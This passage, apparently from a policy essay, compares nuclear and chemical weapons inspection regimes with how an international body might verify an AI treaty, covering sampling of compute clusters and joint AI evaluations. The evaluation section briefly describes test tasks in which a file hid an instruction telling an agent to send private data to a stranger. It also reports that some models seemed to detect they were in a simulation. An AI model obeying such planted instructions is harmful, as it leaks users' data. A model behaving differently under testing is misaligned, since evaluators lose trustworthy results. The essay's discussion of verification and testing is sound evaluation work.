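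The savings can be large, at least in theory. The IAEA measures inspection effort in person-days, each of which is one inspector at a facility for one day. The model agreement allows up to 50 person-days a year for a reactor. For a plant that handles plutonium, the limit is 30 times the square root of the kilograms it holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater, but never less than 450 person-days. A plant with 400 kilograms has a limit of 600. In 1982 the limits for all facilities added up to about 43,000 person-days, and the IAEA and the states had agreed on about a quarter of that.

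Good national systems explain only part of the difference, because the agreement also requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum it needs. According to the booklet, the agency explicitly took the quality of the national or regional system into account where it had special cooperation arrangements, with Japan and with Euratom, the European nuclear authority. The IAEA now plans its inspections for each state as a whole, and its 2016 guidance still lists the national system's technical capability as an important factor.

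### How many clusters to visit

Inspectors can use random sampling to test a regulator's findings without repeating all its work. In a hypothetical country, the national registry lists 200 AI computing clusters. The regulator has approved every entry, but 10 are false. Each of those 10 clusters has hidden capacity for 10^25 operations, so together they could perform the 10^26 operations that the treaty forbids without approval. The inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one of these 10 clusters.

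The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the formula for this problem:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

N is the number of clusters on the list, d is the number of false ones, β is the accepted chance of missing them all, and n is the number to inspect. If inspectors visit n of the N clusters, they miss any one false cluster with probability 1 − n/N, and miss all d with probability roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this last probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

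With N = 200, d = 10 and β = 0.1, the tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.794. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by 200 gives 41.1, so the inspectors need 42 visits. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, explains that the IAEA's formula approximates an exact one. The difference is trivial here, since the exact calculation shows that 41 visits would be just enough and that 42 give about a 91 per cent chance of detection.

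Inspectors do not know in advance how many entries are false. The IAEA therefore works out the smallest number that would matter, by dividing the amount of material a state would need by the average amount in each item. For plutonium it uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone might make a bomb, so if each can held 1 kilogram, d would be 8. In the AI example, d is 10^26 divided by 10^25. The answer has a large effect on the workload:

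| False entries among 200 | Visits for a 90 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 180 |
| 2 | 137 |
| 5 | 74 |
| 10 | 42 |
| 20 | 22 |

An international AI body would also have to choose its chance of detection. The IAEA's glossary lists 20, 50 and 90 per cent as its common low, medium and high levels. If there are 10 false entries, reaching these levels takes 5, 14 and 42 visits. The body could reward a regulator with a good record by moving from the high level to the low one, which would mean 37 fewer visits a year. However, a regulator that later turned dishonest would then probably go undetected for a while. With five visits a year, the inspectors would have only about an even chance of finding any of the 10 false entries within three years.

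### The assumptions behind the 42 visits

The glossary's formula assumes that every item contains the same amount of material. Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that in practice this is generally not quite true, even of nuclear material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* considers an operator who empties as few containers as possible to obtain enough material for a bomb. When the contents vary, the number of containers the operator must falsify also varies, which changes the sample size that inspectors need.

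Computing clusters vary far more than cans from the same production line. If 20 of the 200 clusters were each large enough to perform 10^26 operations alone, a cheat would need to falsify only one of them, and a sample designed to catch cheating at 10 clusters would often miss it. The IAEA applies its formula separately to groups of similar items, and AI inspectors could do the same. They might visit all 20 of the largest clusters and 38 of the other 180, or 58 in total.

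The formula also assumes that an inspector who visits a false cluster will recognise it. This is reasonable for an empty can, but a false computing cluster may have the right number of chips and a forged log. If inspectors recognised only 70 per cent of the false clusters they visited, 42 visits would give them about an 80 per cent chance of exposing at least one, and they would need almost 60 visits to raise that chance to 90 per cent. Spending more time at each cluster might then be better than visiting more of them.

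The inspectors must choose clusters at random and must not reveal the choice early to anyone who could tidy up beforehand. That includes the regulator, which might warn the companies or want to avoid embarrassment. The inspectors should also draw their sample independently of the regulator's. If the regulator had visited 100 of the clusters, about 21 of the inspectors' 42 would be among them. If the regulator had missed or ignored a false entry in one of those 21, its other 99 visits would also be in doubt.

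### Clusters missing from the registry

All these calculations cover only clusters on the registry. If the government has left off another 10, sampling from the registry cannot find them, even if inspectors visit all 200 listed clusters. Better checks of listed clusters also give anyone who is cheating more reason to keep theirs off the registry.

The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness and completeness of a state's declaration. A declaration is correct if it accurately describes the nuclear material the state has declared, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. A national regulator may be unable to confirm that a declaration about AI is complete, since a company can hide a computing cluster from its own government too.

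In the 1980s the IAEA had little means of checking whether a state had submitted all its nuclear material to safeguards. According to its own 1985 booklet, the model agreement provided no specific procedure for this, and the agency's Statute did not allow it to search for secret nuclear activities. Inspectors could only look for signs that the plants they visited were exchanging material with undeclared plants.

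Iraq showed how much inspectors could miss when they checked only what a state had declared. It had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked what it had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. Iraq also sent an official of its Atomic Energy Commission to a 1983 course in the United States on running a national system of accounting for nuclear material, according to the attendee list in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *International Training Course on Implementation of State Systems of Accounting*. In 1991 the Security Council sent inspectors with much wider powers, who uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover. Under the model agreement, routine inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" and to the records.

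In February 1992 the IAEA's Board affirmed that the agency had the right and the obligation to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This did not require a new treaty, because states had already agreed to safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, declared or not. But the IAEA says those agreements gave it only limited tools for finding what a state had hidden. The Board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997 to give the agency better tools.

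### The Additional Protocol and complementary access

A state that accepts the Protocol has to declare its mines, future nuclear plans, relevant manufacturing, the buildings at its nuclear sites, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and exports and imports of specified equipment, as well as its nuclear material. A hidden enrichment plant may contain nothing that appears in the material accounts, but somebody has to build it, supply it and work in it. The wider declarations give the IAEA more facts that a state would have to keep consistent with a secret programme.

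Inspectors can follow up these declarations through complementary access, which lets them go beyond the places they visit in routine inspections. They may use it to look for undeclared material or activities at a nuclear site, to resolve a question or inconsistency in the declarations, or to confirm that a closed facility is out of use. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice, except for the visits at two hours' notice described earlier. Inspectors can look around, measure radiation and wipe dust from surfaces. A few particles in the dust may show that someone enriched uranium there.

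The IAEA can also ask to take environmental samples at a place the state has not declared. If the state cannot let the inspectors in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighbouring place or by other means. However, the Protocol forbids the agency to check the wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The IAEA therefore chooses most places because something there needs an explanation, rather than at random as it would choose cans of plutonium.

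An AI treaty could use trade records in a similar way. Suppose exporters report shipping 500,000 AI chips to a country whose registry accounts for 440,000. The missing 60,000 would fill three data centres of 20,000 chips each. They might also be in a warehouse, broken or resold abroad, so the international body would first ask the government to explain. If its explanation did not match the paperwork, inspectors could ask to visit any warehouse said to hold the chips. The IAEA already compares different states' reports of the same nuclear shipments. For chips that a country made itself, the body would need reports from the factories.

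Such checks cannot guarantee a 90 per cent chance of detection, because nobody knows how many hidden places there are or how visible they would be. The IAEA says it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims instead for "credible assurances". Since the 1990s it has evaluated each state as a whole, using everything it knows about the state's nuclear programme, and has analysed the routes the state could take to obtain material for a weapon. For AI, the equivalent routes would include one large hidden cluster, many small ones, and computing power rented abroad, each of which would leave different traces.

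States are also free not to accept the Protocol. Those that have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and accept the Protocol must take all its measures, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, choose which measures apply to them. Under their basic safeguards agreements, they offer civilian material or facilities, and the IAEA may choose among them. A government that decides what to offer does not need to hide the rest, so a treaty meant to find undeclared AI clusters in the United States and China would have to require much more of both countries than they have accepted under nuclear safeguards.

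## Ways of dividing the work on site

International inspectors, who choose sites by random sampling, have to share the work on site with officials who have their own reasons to inspect. The IAEA has shared inspections for decades with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose inspectors check nuclear plants on behalf of the European Commission. Euratom has more power over the plants than the IAEA. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* (2015), Euratom's inspectors may go anywhere in the European Union and have access to all places, data and staff connected with nuclear material. The Commission can punish a breach with anything from a published warning to the withdrawal of the material.

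Both bodies check whether anyone has diverted material, so they examine much the same things at the same plants. They have tried three ways of sharing the work.

### Observation, joint teams and "one job, one person"

Suppose an inspection of a fuel plant consists of four jobs: weighing drums of uranium powder, checking seals, auditing the records and taking samples. Each job takes one inspector one day.

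In the arrangement called observation, Euratom's inspectors do all four jobs while IAEA inspectors watch. If an IAEA inspector watches every job, the inspection takes eight person-days instead of four.

In a joint team, inspectors from both bodies do each job together. The IAEA's inspector now operates the scales as well as reading them, which gives the agency better evidence, but the inspection still takes eight person-days.

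Under "one job, one person", the two bodies split the jobs. An IAEA inspector might weigh the drums and check the seals while a Euratom inspector audits the records and takes the samples. Each then repeats a small part of the other's work as a quality check, for example by reweighing three of 30 drums. If each inspector spends half a day on these checks, the inspection takes five person-days.

The practice of observation came from the 1973 safeguards agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and seven of Euratom's member states, usually called INFCIRC/193. Under its protocol, IAEA inspectors were to work by observing Euratom's inspectors whenever that was enough for their purposes. They could do more than observe if the two bodies had planned it in advance, or if something unforeseen made it essential and urgent. Euratom had to send the IAEA a list of the items it was going to inspect, so that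 the IAEA could decide which inspections to attend. Afterwards, Euratom had to hand over its inspectors' working papers.

Like the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/193 called for independent measurements without unnecessary duplication. The IAEA and Euratom used joint teams at some plants and observation at others, but by 1990 they were duplicating a great deal of work.

### The New Partnership Approach of 1992

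In *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995), two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, explain why the IAEA and Euratom had given up observation and joint teams. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples from plants in the Euratom countries. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, for a total of more than 600, when about half would have been enough. The treaty had encouraged this duplication. Inspectors normally had to take the IAEA's samples from the same batches and at the same time as Euratom's, and the two bodies then sent them to separate laboratories. They were also developing separate video cameras to watch the same plants.

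Inspectors' time was the larger burden. At one uranium fuel plant in Germany, the IAEA spent 450 person-days a year under the observation arrangement. Two plants that made fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides took 650 and about 400 person-days a year with joint teams. Thorstensen and Chitumbo call these plants extreme cases, but fuel plants of this kind accounted for 60 per cent of the inspection effort under the agreement.

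A working group of the IAEA and Euratom recommended the New Partnership Approach, which Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, Euratom's commissioner, signed in Brussels on 28 April 1992. It replaced observation and joint teams with "one job, one person", plus quality checks. The two bodies would also use the same equipment and laboratories, train inspectors together, and replace inspectors with instruments where they could.

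The IAEA's effort at the German plant fell from 450 person-days a year to 65. Part of the reduction came from sending one inspector to the shorter inspections, and part from making fewer visits, because the IAEA now did only what its own criteria required. Across all the states concerned, its effort fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200.

Part of that fall came from the closure of two large facilities, but Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not say how much. The three fuel plants for which they give figures account for roughly 825 of the 1,800 person-days, and one of those plants was no longer fully operating. The German plant is better evidence for the reform, though they chose it as an extreme case. These figures count only the IAEA's inspectors, so we cannot tell from them whether Euratom worked more or less than before. Both men worked in the IAEA division that ran inspections,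 so they were judging their own work when they said the lighter regime was just as effective.

Plant operators also benefited, because they spent less time on inspections and faced fewer conflicting demands from the two bodies. In return, they gave earlier notice of what they planned to produce and ship.

### Partnership without delegation

Other countries had reason to worry that if Euratom did more of the work under the reform, the IAEA might end up vouching for Europe on the basis of Europe's own assurances. Blix told the IAEA's Board of Governors in June 1992 that he assumed its members would accept a genuine partnership, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA had to have access to all the information it needed and be able to draw its own conclusions.

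Under Blix's rule, a Euratom inspector may do a job for the IAEA if the IAEA receives evidence it can check. The IAEA has delegated its task if it accepts a result only because Euratom reports it.

At ordinary power reactors, the new scheme between the IAEA and Euratom provided for one full check of the nuclear material a year and three shorter inspections at quarterly intervals. A single inspector from either body could carry out a shorter inspection, so in some quarters nobody from the IAEA needed to be there. A Euratom inspector could install and remove the sealed cameras. Devices on the cameras confirmed where the inspector had done this, and staff of both bodies reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg. The IAEA could therefore see for itself whether anyone had moved the fuel, even though Euratom had handled the camera.

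This works only if Euratom could not have altered the camera without the IAEA noticing. In 1995 the engineers were still developing a device to reveal tampering with one of the camera systems. Until they finished, the IAEA had to trust Euratom more at any reactor that used that system. Similarly, a body that relies on a partner's seal needs to confirm that it is the original and that nobody has opened it.

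Two inspecting bodies can also share a laboratory and still reach independent conclusions. The IAEA could include a few samples whose contents it already knew, without telling the laboratory which they were. Wrong results for those samples would show that the laboratory was careless or dishonest.

Sharing a laboratory makes some errors harder to catch. If two laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of missing a discrepancy, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss it is 0.25 per cent. If the two bodies share one laboratory, the chance that both bodies will miss it is 5 per cent. It therefore makes sense to share routine measurements and keep a second laboratory for results that look odd or are very important.

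The IAEA and the Commission went further in 2010, when they agreed to bring in a lighter system of inspections in all EU states without nuclear weapons that had significant nuclear activities. By 2014 they had a security plan for a joint network to monitor plants remotely.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought that other regions could adopt parts of the approach if they had the technical capabilities. Euratom had more than 30 years' experience, its own laboratories, and inspectors who visited the plants regularly or worked there continuously. A new AI regulator would have none of this, so an international AI body would probably have to do more of the work itself at first.

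### Argentina and Brazil

Euratom is a regional body that no single member state controls. Argentina and Brazil, two former nuclear rivals, have no such neutral body between them, so each country's inspectors check the other's plants. These reciprocal inspections began in November 1990, according to a chronology by Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 the two governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run them, and its secretary, Marzo (2025), described the same arrangement in a talk.

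When two countries inspect each other's facilities, the inspectors have a motive to be thorough that national officials lack. A Brazilian who examines a Brazilian nuclear plant may want to spare his government embarrassment, while an Argentine has good reason to look closely. Reciprocity also restrains both sides, since each country must grant at home any access it demands abroad.

Mutual inspection gives less assurance to other countries. If Argentina and Brazil had agreed to overlook each other's secrets, ABACC's findings would have been worthless to Chile. The two countries and ABACC therefore signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA in December 1991, under which the IAEA applies its own safeguards in both countries. The agreement took effect on 4 March 1994, according to the IAEA's *Acuerdo entre la República Argentina, la República Federativa del Brasil* (1994).

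ABACC and the IAEA share some of the work on site. They jointly audit a plant's accounts, using software that ABACC developed and the IAEA adopted in 2004, according to ABACC's timeline. Their inspectors also attend workshops together on topics such as ABACC's procedures for Brazil's uranium enrichment plants. A fault in the shared software could mislead both bodies, as could a fault in a shared laboratory.

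The arrangement has lasted, with ABACC having carried out 1,000 inspections by 2000 and 3,000 by 2018. It also requires considerable coordination. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists one meeting each of the four parties' Liaison Committee and its sub-committee, the 38th coordination meeting between ABACC and the IAEA, and frequent meetings with the national authorities. ABACC (2026) reported that the Liaison Committee held its 24th meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026, shortly after ten new Argentine inspectors had taken ABACC's basic course.

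The United States and China could set up a similar arrangement, in which American inspectors would visit Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors would visit American ones under a small joint agency. Both governments would have a motive to inspect thoroughly, but they might also share an interest in keeping the inspections shallow. Other states would want an international AI body to take part for the same reason that Argentina's and Brazil's neighbours wanted the IAEA involved.

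### One AI evaluation, task by task

Suppose the treaty in the hypothetical case also requires an evaluation before the company releases its model. The national regulator and the international body must find out whether the model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. They have 400 test tasks. The company's engineers type the commands, whichever arrangement the two authorities choose.

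| Task | Observation | Joint team | One job, one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm which model is under test | Regulator compares the fingerprints; inspector watches | Both compare them | Inspector compares them; regulator checks how the company loads the model |
| Choose the test tasks | Regulator chooses; inspector sees the list | Both agree on a list | Each supplies half, sealed until the day |
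| Set up the model's tools and instructions | Regulator directs; inspector watches | Both direct | Regulator directs; inspector tries the setup on a few tasks |
| Run the tests | Regulator directs; inspector watches | Both direct | Regulator directs; inspector repeats some tasks at random |
| Score the results | Regulator scores; inspector reads along | Both score everything | Regulator scores; inspector rescores a random sample |
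| Draw conclusions | Each separately | Each separately | Each separately |

Observation would be the weakest choice. If the model failed a task, an inspector who only watched could not tell whether the regulator had given it poor tools. She also would not know whether the regulator had shown the company the tasks a week earlier.

A joint team would see much more but would need more staff time. If scoring the record of one task takes 20 minutes, one person needs about 17 working days to score 400 tasks. Two people who each score all 400 need about 33 working days between them. Under "one job, one person", the regulator could score all 400 and the inspector 50, for a total of about 19 days. The company would also have to show its setup and results to fewer people, which makes managed access easier.

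If an international inspector rescores a random sample of 50 of the regulator's 400 results, she should do so before she sees the regulator's scores, or she may be inclined to agree with them. If the regulator had falsified 20 of the 400, the sample would have more than a 90 per cent chance of including at least one.

The regulator should not choose all the test tasks, because it could leave out the ones the model is likely to pass. The inspector should also draw her own sample for rescoring, as she would when choosing clusters to visit.

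Two authorities can run a test of an AI system once, copy the complete record, and score it separately, at their own offices if the company allows it. This is an advantage over uranium inspections, where two laboratories need two samples.

### The joint tests of the AI institutes

Government AI institutes have already divided evaluations among themselves. Their network, formed in 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the network's three published exercises. The first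 was a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as help finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Singapore's institute led this part and ran the main tests. The other institutes translated tasks and scored the results in their own languages. Australia, Japan and Korea also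 checked Singapore's scores for the English tasks, an arrangement much like the quality checks between the IAEA and Euratom.

The larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23 per cent. Two other models also scored the results. Depending on the language, their scores differed from the human ones in 15 to 36 per cent of cases for one model and 23 to 41 per cent for the other, and were usually more lenient.

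Such disagreement would make false scores harder to detect in the inspector's sample of 50. If she and an honest regulator would disagree on 15 per cent of the scores, she should expect seven or eight disagreements in her sample even if nobody had cheated. Twenty false scores among the 400 would add only two or three, too few to stand out. She would do better to check whether the disagreements favour the company, since honest mistakes are less likely to do so every time. Agreeing on clear scoring rules before the test would help more.

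Britain's institute led the part on cybersecurity, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia. The three ran two openly available models on 79 simpler hacking tasks and 40 harder ones, with ten attempts at each. They began with the same settings, and each then varied different ones. On the simpler set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model was similarly inconsistent on 39. An inspector who repeats a task once and gets a different result therefore learns very little. She needs several attempts, though in this exercise the uncertainty stopped shrinking much after about five.

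A model can also fail a task because of a problem with the test. The models had technical problems with their virtual machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the problems may have lowered the success rates. In the part on fraud and leaks, some models showed signs of detecting that they were in a simulation. Inspectors who received only the final scores would have missed both problems, so a treaty should give them the full records.

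Even the summary of a joint report needs checking. In one such report, the detailed analysis shows that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, reduced the success of "Model E" and had no effect on "Model F", but the list of key findings swaps the two models. The Canadian and French contributors also give different English results for the same model, 57 and 60 per cent, perhaps because they handled unscorable tasks differently. These discrepancies do little harm in a research report, but an inspectorate that copied its partner's summary could accuse the wrong company.

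The joint tests were voluntary exercises, not inspections, and the United States did not join the third. The institutes had no declaration to check and no rule to enforce, and a poor result had no legal consequence for any developer. Seah and colleagues do not name the models, and they state that the purpose was to improve testing methods rather than measure particular models. Later work has had a similar purpose. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a follow-up to the third exercise, in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested agents on 12 routine office and web tasks, partly to share expertise. In July 2026 the network completed guidance on automated tests, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents as help for evaluators.

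The three exercises are still useful evidence of how governments share this kind of work when nobody is under suspicion. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any of the three exercises. The documents do not show whether the two countries chose this arrangement or had no alternative.

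Adan and colleagues hold that an independent evaluator must be able to run and repeat tests, keep its access over time, and publish its findings without undue influence. An international AI body that only scored records it received from a national regulator would fail the first condition. The body could let the regulator run most tests, as the IAEA leaves some jobs to Euratom, but the treaty would have to give the body the right to rerun any test itself.

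## When the host state resists an inspection

In the hypothetical case, the inspectors counted more chips than the company had declared, and they want to return. The national regulator has helped them so far. Suppose its government now tells it to stop, either because the government secretly ordered the undeclared training run or because it wants to protect a valuable company. The inspectors could hardly tell which, since in both cases the escorts fail to appear and nobody applies for a warrant. If international inspectors can enter only on a national inspector's warrant, as in Australia's chemical inspections, the failure to apply for one is enough to keep them out.

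Nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention both provide stronger inspection powers for suspicious cases. The IAEA can seek a special inspection of a state whose nuclear material accounts are inconsistent, and any party to the Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any other party.

### Special inspections in Romania and North Korea

The IAEA must consult the state before a special inspection. Under the model agreement, it can then see additional records or places only if the state agrees. If the state disagrees, the two sides can go to arbitration, which could take months. In urgent cases the Board of Governors can call on the state to act before arbitration is finished. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, and report the state to the UN Security Council.

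Romania asked the IAEA to carry out a special inspection in the country in 1992. Its communist government had fallen in December 1989, and the new government wanted to clarify what its predecessor had done. The inspectors confirmed that Romanian scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The IAEA's Board informed the Security Council, which had no reason to take further action.

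North Korea resisted an IAEA inspection in 1993. After its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA analysed samples from the site and found signs of several operations over about three years, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that looked like stores for waste from plutonium separation, and that waste could have settled the question. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme, and objected to the agency's use of American intelligence.

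The Board studied the images and gave North Korea a month to let the inspectors in. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council also asked North Korea to admit the inspectors but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for a promise of two new power reactors. The deal put off full inspection until much of the reactor construction was finished, which never happened. Inspectors never examined the two sites, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

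The special inspection in Romania worked because nobody obstructed it. North Korea kept the inspectors out, but the demand for a special inspection turned a technical disagreement about plutonium samples into an open refusal within weeks, and other governments could respond to that. An AI body would want a power that can at least produce an open refusal. It should also expect governments to use North Korea's excuse that the site is military, since they could easily, and perhaps truthfully, say this about a data centre.

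### The challenge inspection and its timetable

The Chemical Weapons Convention was meant to remove the host state's right to refuse an inspection. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) explains that any party may demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The accusing state must supply evidence but need not have been harmed itself, and the accused state must cooperate.

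The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop a challenge inspection only if it judges the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. It has 12 hours to decide, and needs a three-quarters majority of all its members, which is 31 votes. The accusing and accused states may not take part in the decision. The Council normally needs two thirds of its members to decide a matter of substance (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). If a challenge inspection required approval under that rule, its supporters would have to find 28 votes, and 14 states could block it by not voting. Instead, its opponents must find the votes to stop it, and it goes ahead if they can't.

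Bertha describes the idea as "any time, any place", but the Convention gives the host several days before it must open the site:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The OPCW tells the host state which site they want to inspect |
| Within 12 hours of landing | The host begins recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours of landing | The host proposes a different boundary for the site if it rejects the one in the request |
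| Within 36 hours of landing | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The host gives access inside the boundary in the request |

Including the 12 hours' notice, a host that used every deadline could delay the inspectors for five days. The inspection may last 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more. Managed access applies, but a host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. The inspectors' final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection.

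The accusing state may ask to send an observer, either one of its own citizens or someone from a third country. The host should normally accept, and if it refuses, the final report records the refusal. Observers can make recommendations to the inspectors, but they see only as much of the site as the host allows. In a dispute over AI between the United States and China, the host would find it much easier to admit an observer from a third country than an engineer from the other side.

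A five-day delay is far too long for a data centre, though it might be tolerable for a chemical plant, where residue stays in the pipes and drums have to leave by lorry through the gate. A company with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send two terabytes of model weights abroad in about 27 minutes and then delete the originals. A challenge inspection of AI would therefore need a duty to preserve records and limit outgoing traffic from the moment the host receives the request. Inspectors would still have to rely on the host to comply, unless they already held fingerprints of the logs. Chips are harder to hide, because moving 20,000 of them overnight would be noticed.

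After a challenge inspection, the Executive Council must consider the report and any concern about a breach. Trapp finds the Convention "relatively vague" about who determines whether a state has complied. Some negotiators thought each state would judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power.

### Why states have not used it

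Bertha found that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and none appears to have done so since her review. States have helped the OPCW run many mock inspections as practice, and investigators have confirmed chemical attacks in Syria, which gave states cause to request a real one.

One explanation Bertha gives is that the longer states go without a challenge inspection, the more reluctant they become to request one, because the first will attract more attention and higher expectations. If the inspectors then found too little evidence for a clear conclusion, challenge inspections would lose much of their value as a deterrent. An accuser also has to consider that a guilty state could present an inconclusive report as proof of its innocence.

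Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who worked with Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements in 2026, give a more political explanation in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They argue that states do not use challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. This fits Syria, which Russia protected. But Russia would have needed 30 other votes on the Executive Council to stop a challenge inspection there. A patron's protection matters more before an inspection, when a smaller state wonders how the patron might retaliate, and afterwards, when somebody has to act on the result.

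Governments could also take the less confrontational step of asking a state for clarification, either privately or through the Executive Council. In Syria's case, they also set up investigations outside the Convention's procedures. Bertha thinks this is part of the reason to worry about the procedures that went unused.

### Syria and the Joint Investigative Mechanism

In 2014 the OPCW sent a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create the UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible.

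The Mechanism tried to identify the perpetrators in incidents where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used. By late October 2017 it had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. It had also blamed Islamic State for two mustard agent attacks.

The Mechanism's mandate was due to expire in November 2017. On 24 October, two days before the Mechanism delivered its finding on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed an extension, arguing that the Security Council should see the report first. After the report, Russia called the investigation flawed, partly because the investigators had not visited the town, which they had judged too dangerous. Russia vetoed two more extensions on 16 and 17 November, and the Mechanism ended. Because it needed the Council to renew its mandate, one permanent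 member could shut it down without refuting its evidence.

In June 2018, after the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain persuaded the OPCW's members to hold a special session, where no state has a veto. Members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and the organisation formed an Investigation and Identification Team. The Syrian government refused to deal with the team, which worked instead from interviews, samples, weapon fragments, satellite images and expert analysis. Its first four reports, published between April 2020 and February 2024, attributed five attacks to Syrian government forces and one to Islamic State.

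In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state. The government still did not comply. OPCW teams got much better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited the teams in.

Trapp writes that the Convention's methods for dealing with breaches worked well until the attacks in Syria, and that those attacks and the ones in Salisbury then polarised the OPCW's governing bodies. Going around Russia also led states to dispute whether investigations that name a culprit were wise, or even legal. An AI body could expect the same dispute, and it would be better to settle in its treaty whether its inspectors may name a culprit than to vote on it in the middle of a case.

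Investigators could do much of their work from outside Syrian government territory because a chemical attack leaves victims, craters and residue, often in places the attacker does not control. A secret training run leaves no comparable evidence until somebody uses the model. If a government shut out AI inspectors, they would have satellite images, trade records and perhaps a defector's testimony. This evidence might justify an accusation but would rarely prove what the chips had computed.

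### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the most important current case of a state refusing inspectors, though an unusual one because it had just been bombed. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, complaining that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

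The sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan have been closed to inspectors since Israel and the United States bombed them. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants at these sites, the only ones known to have been working at the time. Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors were to visit it the next day, but the attack prevented them, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), which relies on press accounts of a confidential IAEA report.

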